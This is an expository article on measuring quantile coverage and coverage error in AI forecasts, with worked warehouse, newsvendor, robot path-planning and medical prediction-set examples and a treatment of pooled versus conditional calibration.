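# Quantile coverage as a measure of calibrated uncertainty in deployed AI predictions

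## Quantile forecasts, prediction intervals and coverage

Many AI systems predict quantities, such as tomorrow's electricity load, next week's hospital admissions or the number of orders a warehouse will receive. Some return only a single number, while others also report how uncertain it is, usually as quantiles or ranges, for example "90% sure that demand stays below 130". Anyone who records the forecasts and the outcomes can test such statements by counting how often demand stayed below the limit. A forecast's coverage is the share of outcomes that fall below the stated quantile or inside the stated range, and its coverage error is the gap between that share and the stated probability. If a system states its upper limits with 90% confidence but only 80% of outcomes stay below them, people who plan by those limits run short twice as often as they expect.

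Quantiles are a compact way to record a forecast. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which pooled predictions from many research teams during the pandemic, asked each team for a median and the endpoints of eleven prediction intervals, a total of 23 quantiles per forecast. Bracher, Ray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that quantiles describe a forecast in reasonable detail whatever the size of the numbers, whereas a fixed set of bins would have had to be chosen in advance to suit every place and week.

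### Counting coverage by hand

A quantile forecast at level τ is a number that the outcome should fall at or below with probability τ. The 50% quantile is the median. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, where α is the miss rate the forecaster allows. Two quantile forecasts make an interval. If 10% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile and 10% fall above the 90% quantile, the remaining 80% lie between them, and α is 0.2.

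Suppose a warehouse's model forecasts daily demand for one product, and for ten days running it gives a 10% quantile of 80 units, a 50% quantile of 100 and a 90% quantile of 130. (A real system would change its numbers from day to day. The counting works in the same way, with each outcome set against its own day's forecast.)

| Day | Demand | At or below 80 | At or below 100 | At or below 130 | Between 80 and 130 |
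|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 84 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 133 | no | no | no | no |
| 4 | 108 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | 77 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | 121 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 7 | 99 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | 141 | no | no | no | no |
| 9 | 112 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 10 | 104 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Count | | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 |

Nominal coverage is the share of outcomes that should fall below a quantile, or inside an interval, if the stated probabilities are right. Empirical coverage is the share that did. Coverage error is empirical minus nominal coverage. The 90% quantile had empirical coverage of 80%, so its coverage error is −10 percentage points. The miss rate is one minus coverage, so demand exceeded the 90% quantile on 20% of days rather than the nominal 10%. The 10% quantile had no coverage error. The interval from 80 to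 130 contained seven outcomes instead of the expected eight, so its coverage error is also −10 points.

Ten days are weak evidence. Even if the 90% quantile were exactly right and the days were independent, the outcome would exceed it on two or more of the ten days about 26% of the time.

For an interval or an upper limit, a negative coverage error means undercoverage, or overconfidence. For a lower limit, a positive error means overconfidence. If 20% of outcomes fell below the 10% quantile, for example, the error would be +10 points, and the forecast would be overconfident because the limit is too high. Published work also differs on the order of subtraction. For intervals, *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) subtracts empirical coverage from nominal coverage, so overconfidence gives a positive error. Anyone comparing two reports therefore has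 to check which sign convention each one uses.

A forecast with many quantiles has many coverage errors, which researchers often summarize in one number. Chung, Rumack and Gupta (2023), in *Parity Calibration*, compute empirical coverage at 100 evenly spaced levels and average the absolute gaps. For the three levels of the warehouse forecast, this average is (0 + 10 + 10) / 3, or about 6.7 points. An average of absolute gaps doesn't show whether the forecasts were too narrow or too wide. Signed gaps show the direction, but a surplus at one level can cancel a shortfall at another when they are averaged, so the errors at the levels that matter for a decision should also be reported separately.

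### Confidence intervals and classifier probabilities

Prediction intervals are easy to confuse with confidence intervals, which are ranges for an unknown fixed quantity such as a long-run average. The ten days above have a mean of 107.5, and the usual textbook formula gives an 80% confidence interval for average daily demand of about 99 to 116. Only four of the ten days fall inside it, which is not an error because the interval is for the average rather than for single days. With ten thousand days of similar data, it would shrink to about half a unit wide, while a range meant to hold 80% of single days would still be about 50 units wide. A manager who stocked by the confidence interval would often run out. Machine learning papers use these terms loosely, and several of those discussed below call a prediction interval a "confidence interval".

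Classifier calibration is closely related to quantile coverage. A classifier assigns a probability to a fixed event, such as demand exceeding 120 the next day, and that probability varies from day to day. In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues call a forecasting method calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen with relative frequency p. To check this, an evaluator gathers the days on which the classifier gave roughly 30% and counts how often the event happened, then does the same for 40% and other probabilities.

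A quantile forecast keeps the probability fixed while the threshold changes from day to day. The event "demand falls at or below today's 90% quantile" has a stated probability of 90% every day, whether the quantile is 130 or 300. The evaluator can therefore count all days together instead of sorting them into bins. But checking quantiles and checking probabilities for a fixed threshold do not substitute for each other. A system can give well-calibrated probabilities that demand will exceed 120 and still have poor 90% quantiles, because demand on the extreme days that determine the 90% quantile may be far above 120.

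### Where the quantiles come from

The most direct way to get a quantile out of a model is to train the model on a loss whose minimum is that quantile. Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, trace the method to work by Koenker and Bassett in 1978 and describe it as a generalisation of a familiar fact: the number that minimises the sum of absolute errors is the median. Weighting the errors asymmetrically moves the minimum to another quantile. The weighted error, now known as the pinball loss, is, for a forecast q and an outcome y,

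loss(q, y) = τ · (y − q) if y ≥ q

loss(q, y) = (1 − τ) · (q − y) if y < q

At τ = 0.9, each unit by which demand exceeds the forecast q adds 0.9 to the loss, and each unit by which demand falls below q adds 0.1. The expected loss is therefore lowest when q is high enough that demand is nine times as likely to fall below it as above it.

To see where they balance, raise q by a small step d. Let F(q) be the probability that the outcome falls at or below q. With that probability the forecast was already high enough, and the step adds (1 − τ) · d to the loss. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome lies above, and the step saves τ · d. The expected change is

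(1 − τ) · F(q) · d − τ · (1 − F(q)) · d = (F(q) − τ) · d

Raising the forecast q lowers the expected loss while F(q) is below τ and increases it once F(q) is above τ. The expected loss is therefore smallest where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ quantile.

The warehouse data are consistent with this. At q = 130, the average pinball loss over the ten days is 3.65. Eight of the ten outcomes lie at or below 130, so F is 0.8, and each extra unit should reduce the loss by 0.1. Raising q to 133 does reduce it to 3.35. The loss stays at 3.35 for every q up to 141, because nine of the ten outcomes lie at or below any forecast in that range, and it rises beyond 141.

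Training with the pinball loss pushes a model toward its nominal coverage only on the data used to compute the loss. A flexible model can fit its training outcomes closely and then set its intervals too narrow for new ones, so it can still miss its nominal coverage in deployment. One response is conformal prediction, which widens or narrows intervals based on past errors.

A model can also predict a whole distribution, from which the quantiles are calculated. If it outputs a normal distribution with mean 105 and standard deviation 20, the 90% quantile is 105 + 1.28 × 20, or about 131. These quantiles are only as accurate as the assumed shape of the distribution. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this on time-series foundation models, which are general-purpose forecasters that work on new series without retraining. They kept the body of each model and trained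 different output layers. Layers that predicted quantiles directly, a heavier-tailed Student's t distribution, or a mixture of several types of distribution had very similar calibration errors. The layer that predicted a normal distribution did worse, and its intervals were consistently too wide. The researchers suspect that the normal curve is too rigid to match real data.

Models can also produce samples, from which quantiles can be estimated. A weather service runs its simulation many times from slightly different starting points, which is called an ensemble, and the 90% quantile is roughly the value that nine runs in ten stay at or below. The estimate is weakest at the extremes because few samples fall there. With 100 runs, the 99% quantile depends on the highest one or two. Sampling also helps with long forecasts. Many time-series models predict only a limited number of steps ahead and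 must feed their own predictions back in to go further. If they feed back only the median, they treat it as an observed value and ignore the uncertainty accumulated so far. One remedy is to draw a random value at each step and repeat the whole run many times, so that the spread of the runs reflects that uncertainty. Of the remedies that Adler and colleagues compared, this one gave the better coverage, although every model that fed its own predictions back remained overconfident over long stretches.

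A language model can also state a range in words when asked for bounds that should hold with 90% probability, but its training may not have tied those words to a frequency. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small models of the time for ranges on Fermi questions, which call for an order-of-magnitude estimate, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The ranges from GPT-4o mini covered 63% of the true answers at a nominal 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%, so asking for more certainty had no visible effect on coverage. Ranges built from the probabilities that the same model assigned to its possible answers did much better, covering 85%, 89% and 90% at the same three levels. The model's stated ranges therefore left out some of the uncertainty present in those probabilities.

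Larger models came closer to nominal coverage but still fell short. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,000 questions about future quantities and let them search a news archive before answering. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced 90% intervals that contained the true value 79.1% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all eleven, and these figures may not apply to them.

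### Sharpness and the interval score

A forecaster can hit any coverage target without knowing anything about the quantity being forecast. For example, a forecaster who gives an infinite range on nine days and an empty range on the tenth has exactly 90% coverage at the end of every ten days, because the infinite range always contains the outcome and the empty one never does. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes this forecaster among its baselines, under the name "Trivial Predictor", to check the coverage metrics. A variant chooses the infinite range at random with probability 90% and the empty range otherwise. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) points out that this variant has the right coverage for every kind of case but reveals nothing about the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024)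 uses the same construction as its benchmark for an uninformative answer.

The trivial forecaster lacks sharpness, which is how narrow the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) propose in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that forecasters should make their forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. One of their simulations gives a more realistic example than the infinite range. Each day, the simulation draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and predicts the distribution the outcome is drawn from. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and predicts the long-run distribution every day, with mean 0 and variance 2. Both have correct coverage at every level, but the ideal forecaster's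 80% intervals are about 2.6 units wide and the climatological forecaster's about 3.6. Stricter forms of calibration exist partly because coverage cannot distinguish between two such forecasters.

The interval score puts width and misses into one number. For an interval from l to u with allowed miss rate α, and an outcome y, it is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) · (l − y) if y falls below l

score = (u − l) if y falls inside

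score = (u − l) + (2/α) · (y − u) if y falls above u

A lower score is better. Each day's score is the width of the interval plus, on a miss, a penalty proportional to the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. The penalty per unit of distance rises as the allowed miss rate, α, falls. In the warehouse example α is 0.2, so the penalty is 10 per unit. On day 8 demand was 141 and the interval ended at 130, so the score was 50 + 10 × 11 = 160. On each of the seven covered days the score is the width, 50. The average over all ten days is 67. An interval from 70 to 145 would have covered every outcome but scored 75. An interval from 80 to 135 would have covered eight of the ten outcomes and scored 64, the best of the three.

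The right coverage gets the better score here because the score is the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends, multiplied by 2/α, and each pinball loss has its lowest expected value at the true quantile. For the warehouse, the losses are 3.05 at the lower end and 3.65 at the upper, and multiplying their sum by 10 gives 67 again. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting honest quantiles. Statisticians call scores with this property proper.

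The pinball loss also penalises the trivial forecaster. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) analyses a version with finite ranges, which uses the largest permitted radius, D, for a share 1 − α of the time and a radius of zero for the rest. Its coverage error over T steps is at most 1/T. If every outcome lies at a distance of D/2 from the centre of the range, a constant radius of D/2 has zero loss, whereas the trivial forecaster's average loss per step is α(1 − α)D, or 0.09D at a nominal 90%, and does not fall as T grows.

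Neither score replaces measuring coverage directly. Both are in the units of the outcome, so products with large values dominate an average over many products. Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms before scoring for that reason. A more serious problem is that each score combines calibration and sharpness in one number, so an accurate forecaster can score well even if its stated probabilities are off. On a set of blood glucose readings, Adler and colleagues found that ARIMA, a classical statistical model, ranked as the best calibrated on a scaled pinball loss but not on a measure based on coverage alone. Readers need the coverage to check whether a provider's 90% limits hold 90% of the time, and a score to judge whether those limits are useful.

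### Checking each tail

Interval coverage can also be right because two errors cancel. Suppose the warehouse's 80% band again runs from 80 to 130, and over 100 days demand falls below it on 2 days and above it on 18. The band contains 80 of the 100 outcomes, so its coverage error is zero. But its lower quantile covers 2% of outcomes against a nominal 10%, and its upper quantile covers 82% against a nominal 90%, so each has a coverage error of −8 points. These errors cancel because the interval's coverage is the upper quantile's coverage minus the lower quantile's.

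Both quantiles are too low, as they would be if demand had grown since training but the band had not moved. Bosse and colleagues recommend using quantile coverage to find which end of an interval is wrong, because it checks the 5% and 95% quantiles separately, while the coverage of a 90% interval combines them. A warehouse manager who stocks 130 units, expecting to run out on 10 days in 100, runs out on 18, even though the band's published coverage is perfect.

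## Why coverage error can serve as a safety measure

When a 90% limit covers only 82% of days, as in the warehouse example, the manager runs short more often than anyone agreed to. Many other decisions rest on a stated limit in the same way. Staffing and energy trading depend on how costly the worst plausible outcomes are, as Meyer, Sole and colleagues point out in *t0* (2026). The case for treating coverage error as a safety measure in such settings has three premises:

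1. Someone acts as if the outcome will respect the stated limit.
2. That action is safe whenever the outcome does respect it.
3. The stated coverage holds where people use the system.

If the first two hold, harm can occur only when an outcome breaks the limit, so the rate of harm is at most the miss rate. If the third holds as well, the miss rate is α, the rate the user accepted. Where it fails, coverage error gives the difference:

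rate of harm ≤ miss rate = α − coverage error

The bound on the failure rate is the accepted miss rate minus the coverage error, so undercoverage, which is a negative error, raises the bound. If a nominal 99% limit covers only 96% of outcomes, the coverage error is −3 points and the bound rises from 1% to 4%. The same error on an 80% limit raises the bound from 20% to 23%. A coverage error is therefore hard to interpret without the accepted miss rate.

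The formula gives an upper bound on the rate of harm, and the true rate may be much lower because many misses are harmless. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (Simeone, 2026) gives a short proof of a general version. An agent cannot see the state of the world but has a set of states that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. For each action, the agent finds the worst result over the states in the set, then takes the action whose worst result is best (the max-min rule). Call the worst result of that action G. The agent gets at least G whenever the true state is in the set, which happens with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution or the model that produced the set.

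### Ordering stock

The newsvendor problem is the standard example of a decision that depends on a quantile. A seller orders once, before knowing demand, and cannot carry leftovers into the next day. If each unit of unmet demand costs 19 and each unsold unit costs 1, the shortage cost divided by the sum of the two costs is 19 / (19 + 1) = 0.95. The seller's daily cost is 20 times the pinball loss at the 0.95 level, so the order that minimizes expected cost is the 95% quantile of demand.

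In this example, demand follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. The seller always orders the forecaster's stated 95% quantile. The table gives the expected daily cost when that quantile is right and when it is wrong.

| True level of the "95%" forecast | Order | Days with a shortage | Cost of surplus | Cost of shortages | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 117 | 20% | 19 | 42 | 61 |
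| 95% | 133 | 5% | 33 | 8 | 41 |
| 99.9% | 162 | 0.1% | 62 | 0.1 | 62 |

With the 80% quantile, the seller saves a little on unsold stock and pays five times as much for shortages. The seller follows the right rule but still runs short four times as often as intended, because the forecast's coverage is lower than stated.

*One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) describes the winning entry in VN2, an inventory competition, which chose its service level by the same ratio. Its model gave only single-number forecasts, so the entrants added a safety buffer that grew with the square root of the forecast and used a normal curve to convert the service level into units. They present this as a lightweight rule and don't claim it is exactly optimal. Someone still has to check whether the orders meet the target service level by counting how often demand stays below them.

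In *CENTILE*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a forecasting model of the same name, built for data from computer systems and networks. They replayed hourly traffic from a national internet provider, set each link's capacity to a forecast quantile, and recorded how often traffic exceeded it. They compared the model with Chronos-Bolt, a general-purpose forecaster that they used without retraining. Chronos-Bolt's highest available quantile is 90%.

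| Quantile used as capacity | Nominal miss rate | Chronos-Bolt | CENTILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 48.7% | 42.8% |
| 80% | 20% | 23.0% | 17.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| 95% | 5% | none | 4.7% |

An operator who relied on Chronos-Bolt's 90% limit would have run short of capacity about 30% more often than planned. Yet Chronos-Bolt has the smaller average absolute coverage error over the three levels that both models offer, 2.5 points against CENTILE's 3.6, because CENTILE's median is much too high. Ranking the models by that average would therefore mislead an operator who needs a safe 90% limit.

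### Planning a path around pedestrians

A robot in a crowd has to keep its distance from people whose next positions it can only predict. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) turns prediction regions into a guarantee for a whole trip. A neural network predicts each pedestrian's position at each future step. The researchers run the network on recorded trajectories held out from training, measure each prediction's distance from the true position, and use a high quantile of those distances as the radius of a circle around every new prediction.

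The planner then accepts only paths that stay at least a fixed safety distance from every circle. If that distance is 0.5 metres and the radius is 1.2 metres, the robot keeps at least 1.7 metres from the predicted position, and a pedestrian anywhere inside the circle is at least 0.5 metres away. The first two premises are built into the design because the software enforces the limit and the geometry makes the path safe when the limit holds.

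A trip has many steps, and a miss at any of them could cause a collision. The chance of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the chances at each step, whether or not the steps are independent. To keep the total at or below δ over T steps, the researchers allow each step a miss rate of δ/T. With δ at 5% and 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%, so its circles must cover 99.75% of outcomes. With 95% coverage at each step, the bound would be 20 × 5% = 100%, which guarantees nothing. Coverage errors add up in the same way. If the 99.75% circles actually cover 99%, the error at each step is only 0.75 percentage points, but the bound for the trip rises from 5% to 20%.

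Zhang and colleagues apply the same sum to the job queue of a supercomputer, where a reserved slot depends on several running jobs finishing on time. If ten jobs must all finish within their estimates with 95% probability, each estimate has to be a 99.5% quantile. Their main scheduling experiments used the median instead, which puts the bound on the chance of at least one overrun at 100% for just two jobs. The guarantee therefore cannot explain the faster scheduling they report.

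Lindemann and colleagues tested their circles in two simulators. In the first, three pedestrians stayed inside all the circles in 498 of 500 test trajectories, or 99.6% against a nominal 95%. In the second, a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians and broke the safety distance in 1 of 100 runs. That result is encouraging but does not test the theorem exactly. Each run had 60 steps, but the researchers divided the 5% failure allowance by only 30 because they had too few recorded trajectories to divide it further, so the bound for a full run was 10%. They also used the smallest radius computed for each prediction distance, and let the planner relax the distance rule so that it always had a solution.

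The theorem assumes that new pedestrians move like the recorded ones, that the robot's path does not change how they move, and that the planner finds an acceptable path at every step. People do step aside for a car, or freeze, so the researchers argue only that the second assumption holds approximately when the car drives cautiously. The third becomes harder to meet as the circles grow. Adding up the miss rates also overstates the risk when misses cluster in the same few trajectories. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) reports a different construction that gave tighter regions in experiments.

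### Prediction sets and cautious decision makers

A range contains less information than a full probability distribution, and for some purposes the missing information matters. Simeone shows that an agent that wants the best average result needs the probabilities of the possible states, given what it has observed. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that a cautious agent, which wants the highest result it can guarantee with probability 1 − α, does not need these probabilities. Financial risk managers call this guaranteed result value-at-risk.

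One result is that, when α is below 0.5, the max-min rule gives an agent who knows only the prediction sets and their average coverage the best guarantee under the least favourable distribution consistent with that coverage. A stronger result is that, if the sets are well designed, the rule achieves the same average guarantee as the best policy of an agent who knows the true distribution. For this kind of caution, reducing the whole distribution to a well-designed set therefore doesn't weaken the average guarantee.

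In the paper's medical example, the researchers trained a classifier on chest X-rays with four possible labels and scored four responses from 0 to 10, using a table they drew up with AI assistance. If a patient's set contains pneumonia and COVID-19, antibiotics score 10 for pneumonia and 3 for COVID-19, while quarantine scores 3 and 10. Further testing scores 7 and 8, and doing nothing scores 0 for both. The max-min rule picks testing, which guarantees a score of at least 7.

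For a patient who is 85% likely to be healthy and 15% likely to have COVID-19, doing nothing has an expected score of 8.5 and testing has 4.6, so an agent that maximises the average score sends the patient home. If the prediction set contains both conditions, an agent that follows the max-min rule orders the test. In the experiment, the policy that maximised the average score chose no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. The max-min policy, with α at 2%, reduced this to below 10% and lowered the average score by less than 5%.

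The theorem's optimality result for risk-averse agents applies only if the agent knows how good or bad each action is under each outcome and the prediction sets are designed around those values. An off-the-shelf 90% interval with correct coverage still gives a guarantee, though usually a weaker one. The practical algorithm also requires exchangeability, which means that past and new cases could be reordered without changing their joint probability.

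The coverage guarantee is also an average over all cases. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, warn that a dangerous action can look acceptable because safer decisions offset it. Suppose a system recommends surgery for 10% of patients, and its prediction sets miss the true condition in 30% of those cases but only 2% of the others. The overall miss rate is 4.8%, which is within a 5% limit despite the high miss rate among surgery patients. Zhu and colleagues therefore require coverage to hold separately for each action. This is harder to achieve because changing the sets also changes which patients fall under each action. Their method handles a finite list of actions and can be more conservative than necessary.

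### Whether the premises hold

People often don't act on the limit. In newsvendor experiments, they tend to order too close to average demand. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found similar biases in most of the five language models it tested as inventory managers. ChatGPT-4.1 and a Gemini 2.5 model largely avoided them in the newsvendor task. Newer models have since replaced all five. The paper describes the bias as an incomplete adjustment from the mean towards the best order. In the example above, a manager who goes only halfway from 100 to 133 orders about 116 and runs short on 21% of days. The forecast is perfect, but shortages are about as frequent as if its "95%" quantile were really the 80% quantile.

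One way to keep people from departing from the forecast limit is to automate the decision, as the path planner and the capacity rule do by applying the limit directly. Where people still decide how much to order, an evaluator can measure the coverage of both the forecast and the order. If demand stays below the 95% forecast on 95% of days but below the order on only 79%, the problem is how people use the forecast, and recalibrating the model won't fix it.

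The second premise, that the action is safe whenever the limit holds, depends on what else can go wrong. For example, a fully stocked warehouse can still miss deliveries if its van breaks down. Coverage bounds only the harm that occurs when the forecast quantity crosses its limit, so a safety case has to count harm from other causes separately and add it to that bound.

A subtler difficulty arises when the outcome depends on the action. A patient's recovery depends on the treatment, so a doctor needs a range for each one. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the max-min rule to this case and studies what guarantee on the ranges would justify it. Even if coverage is correct for each treatment, the chosen range can miss more often, because picking the treatment with the best-looking range favours ranges that are too optimistic. With ten treatments and a 5% miss rate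 for each, the chance that the chosen range misses could be as high as 50%. An evaluator can add up the miss rates, as for the robot's trip, or measure coverage for the treatments that doctors actually chose.

Coverage error tests the third premise directly, but only for the cases that the evaluator counted. Coverage can be right on average but wrong in a subgroup or after conditions change. In *Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026), store sales forecasts that often passed an overall check failed once the check took account of promotions and Saturdays. The safety argument still holds if the user measures coverage on the cases that matter for the decision, because the bound applies to any set of cases for which all three premises hold.

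### Small misses and disastrous ones

Coverage counts a shortage of one unit and a shortage of a thousand as the same event. Value-at-risk has a similar problem, familiar to financial risk managers. It is the loss at the threshold of the worst fraction α of cases, so it does not reflect how large the losses beyond that threshold are. Expected shortfall reflects their size because it is the average loss within that fraction.

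In the newsvendor example, demand on a shortage day exceeds the order by about 8 units on average. Suppose that on one shortage day in ten, a hospital places an emergency order that takes demand 300 units above the 95% quantile. The quantile and its coverage stay the same, but the average shortage on those days rises to about 38 units and the expected daily cost rises from 41 to 69. The best order is still 133, because when cost is proportional to the size of the shortage, the best order is the quantile given by the newsvendor ratio. Coverage is therefore enough to choose the right order here, but it doesn't measure how much the misses will cost.

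In other cases, ignoring severity leads to the wrong action as well. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, replace value-at-risk with expected loss and derive the worst expected loss that is consistent with a set's coverage. If the worst loss outside the set is larger than the worst loss inside, it is

worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

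The paper returns to the X-ray example, using losses instead of scores and making severe mistakes count ten times as much. Consider a patient whose set contains only "normal". Doing nothing has a loss of 0 if the set is right and up to 100 if it is wrong, so its worst expected loss is 100α. Testing has a loss of 6 if the patient is healthy and at most 3 otherwise, so its worst expected loss is 6. The max-min rule uses only the losses for labels inside the set, so it always selects doing nothing. Under the formula, testing is the better choice once α exceeds 6%.

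Their experiments agree with this calculation. Under the original losses, their method and the max-min method of Kiyani and colleagues had similar worst-case losses. When the loss from severe mistakes was ten times as large, the max-min method's losses rose sharply as α grew, while their method's losses remained stable and it made almost no critical mistakes.

The severity objection is therefore correct, but coverage still matters in a different role. In the formula, α is the weight on the worst losses, so undercoverage raises expected harm in proportion to how bad a miss can be. If the loss can reach 100 outside the prediction set and is zero inside it, a coverage error of −3 points adds 3 to the worst-case expected loss. A user can also place the limit where serious harm begins, such as the water level that overtops a flood wall, and a provider can publish the average size of the misses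 as well as their frequency. If losses have no upper bound, the formula has no finite value, and coverage can limit how often harm occurs but not how much of it to expect.

### The cost of too much coverage

A provider can lower the miss rate by widening every range, and a user who checks only for undercoverage will count that as an improvement. But in the newsvendor table, ordering the 99.9% quantile under a 95% label costs as much as ordering the 80% quantile, even though the first has a coverage error of +4.9 points and the second has one of −15 points.

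In the supercomputer logs that Zhang and colleagues used, users declare a time limit for each job and the system stops any job that reaches it, so the limits have 100% coverage by construction. The median declared limit was six hours, but the median job took about 21 minutes. The scheduler tries to fit short jobs into gaps in the queue, and a 21-minute job with a six-hour limit rarely fits. In one replay, a job's total time from submission to completion averaged about 95 times its running time when the scheduler used the users' limits, and 22 times when it used CENTILE's median forecasts. The median is a reasonable forecast here because a job that overruns it keeps running until it reaches the user's limit.

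Motion planning researchers call this the freezing robot problem. When the regions around pedestrians become large enough, every path crosses one and the robot stops. Lindemann and colleagues could not find an acceptable route for the car at the junction when they planned the entire trip at the start. Replanning at each step kept the regions smaller, and in their other scenario it also cut the average path cost from 414 to 367.

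Overly wide ranges can undermine safety as well as efficiency. A manager who sees 60 surplus units wasted day after day has good reason to start ordering less than the limit, and the first premise then fails. The remedy is to treat positive coverage errors as faults too and to report sharpness alongside coverage. Some wide ranges are justified because the case is uncertain. For these, Simeone's framework includes the option to abstain and pass the decision to a person or a larger model.

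### Disasters too rare to count

The argument is weakest for events that almost never happen. If a limit misses on one day in 10,000, as intended, it has about a 69% chance of no misses in ten years. If it misses twice as often, the chance is still about 48%. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the limit is sound rather than twice as risky, and the number of outcomes needed to tell the difference grows quickly as the accepted miss rate shrinks.

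An evaluator can get more data in three ways, each of which adds an assumption. Checking the 90% and 95% quantiles gives many more misses to count, but these are evidence about the 99.99% quantile only if the same process produces ordinary and extreme days. A flood forecast may be well calibrated for normal rain and fail when a dam breaks. Pooling hundreds of sites gives many more outcomes, but a single storm may hit all the sites at once, and those outcomes then amount to little more than one event. Counting near misses, such as water within half a metre of the top of the wall, works if near misses and disasters have the same causes. When none of these assumptions is credible, coverage error cannot be the main evidence of safety, and the operator has to rely on physical safety margins and stress tests.

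## Average and conditional calibration, measured on current models

Most forecasting models make many forecasts at once. Each morning a warehouse's model might predict demand for every day of the coming week, and the manager might use tomorrow's forecast to schedule staff and the forecast for seven days ahead to order stock. Suppose the 90% quantiles cover 90% of all outcomes but only 84% of those a week ahead. The published coverage matches the target, but the manager orders stock using a limit that demand exceeds 16% of the time instead of 10%. An evaluator therefore has to decide which forecasts to group together when measuring coverage.

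### Four requirements of increasing strictness

Pooled coverage is the share of outcomes covered across all forecasts, whatever their horizon (the number of steps between the last observation and the outcome). For a model that forecasts many steps at once, this is marginal coverage. Horizon-wise coverage is that share calculated separately for each horizon, so if the target is 90%, the forecasts for tomorrow have to cover 90% of outcomes, and so do the forecasts for next week.

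Quantile-conditioned coverage also groups forecasts by their predicted value. Demand should stay at or below the 90% quantile on 90% of the days when that quantile was about 130 units, and also on 90% of the days when it was about 300. This matters to anyone who acts only on high or only on low forecasts, such as a manager who calls in extra staff whenever the quantile passes 250.

Conditional coverage is the strictest form. It requires the stated share of outcomes to fall at or below the predicted quantile among cases with the same features. Features are all the information available to the model before the outcome, such as the weekday, season, promotions and recent sales. The model computes its quantile from those features, so cases with the same features and horizon have the same predicted quantile. A forecast with correct conditional coverage therefore also has correct quantile-conditioned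 coverage.

The reverse doesn't hold. The climatological forecaster described earlier gives the same 90% quantile, 1.81, every day. Sorting its forecasts by predicted quantile puts them all in one group, where 90% of outcomes fall at or below 1.81. But the forecaster doesn't use μ, which it could have observed. The quantile covers only 43% of outcomes on days when μ is 2 and 99.8% when μ is −1.

Evaluators can rarely measure conditional coverage directly because two cases seldom have identical features, and no method can guarantee it without further assumptions about the data. Quantile-conditioned coverage is a useful compromise because it sorts cases by a single number that every quantile forecast includes, the predicted quantile.

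### Why each error is at least as large as the one before

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), which appeared in November, defines an error for each of the three requirements that an evaluator can measure. Take one quantile level τ. Let r(h) be the coverage error at horizon h, and let c(h, q) be the coverage among forecasts at that horizon whose predicted quantile is q. Then

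pooled error = | average over horizons of r(h) |

horizon-wise error = average over horizons of | r(h) |

quantile-conditioned error = average over horizons and forecasts of | c(h, q) − τ |

Each error is then averaged over the nine levels from 10% to 90%.

The three formulas differ in when they take the absolute value. The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, and the two are equal only if all the errors have the same sign. The horizon-wise error is therefore at least as large as the pooled error, and the difference between them measures how much overcoverage at some horizons offsets undercoverage at others. Splitting the forecasts at each horizon by predicted quantile likewise cannot lower the measured error, because coverage at a horizon is the average of c(h, q) over the forecasts made at that horizon.

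The warehouse gives a small example. Its 90% quantile has the following coverage at two horizons, with half the forecasts in each column.

| Horizon | Low predicted quantile | High predicted quantile | All forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next day | 93% | 99% | 96% |
| Week ahead | 72% | 96% | 84% |

The pooled error is zero, because 96% and 84% average to 90%. The horizon-wise error is 6 points. Splitting the next-day forecasts by predicted quantile leaves their error at 6 points, because both groups overcover, by 3 and 9 points. The week-ahead errors are −18 and +6 points, whose absolute values average to 12, so the quantile-conditioned error is 9 points, the mean of 6 and 12. A manager who orders a week ahead on a day with a low forecast faces an error of 18 points, larger than all three summary errors.

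By the same reasoning, an error based on full conditional coverage would be at least as large as the quantile-conditioned error. For the climatological forecaster, the full conditional error would be large and the quantile-conditioned error would be zero.

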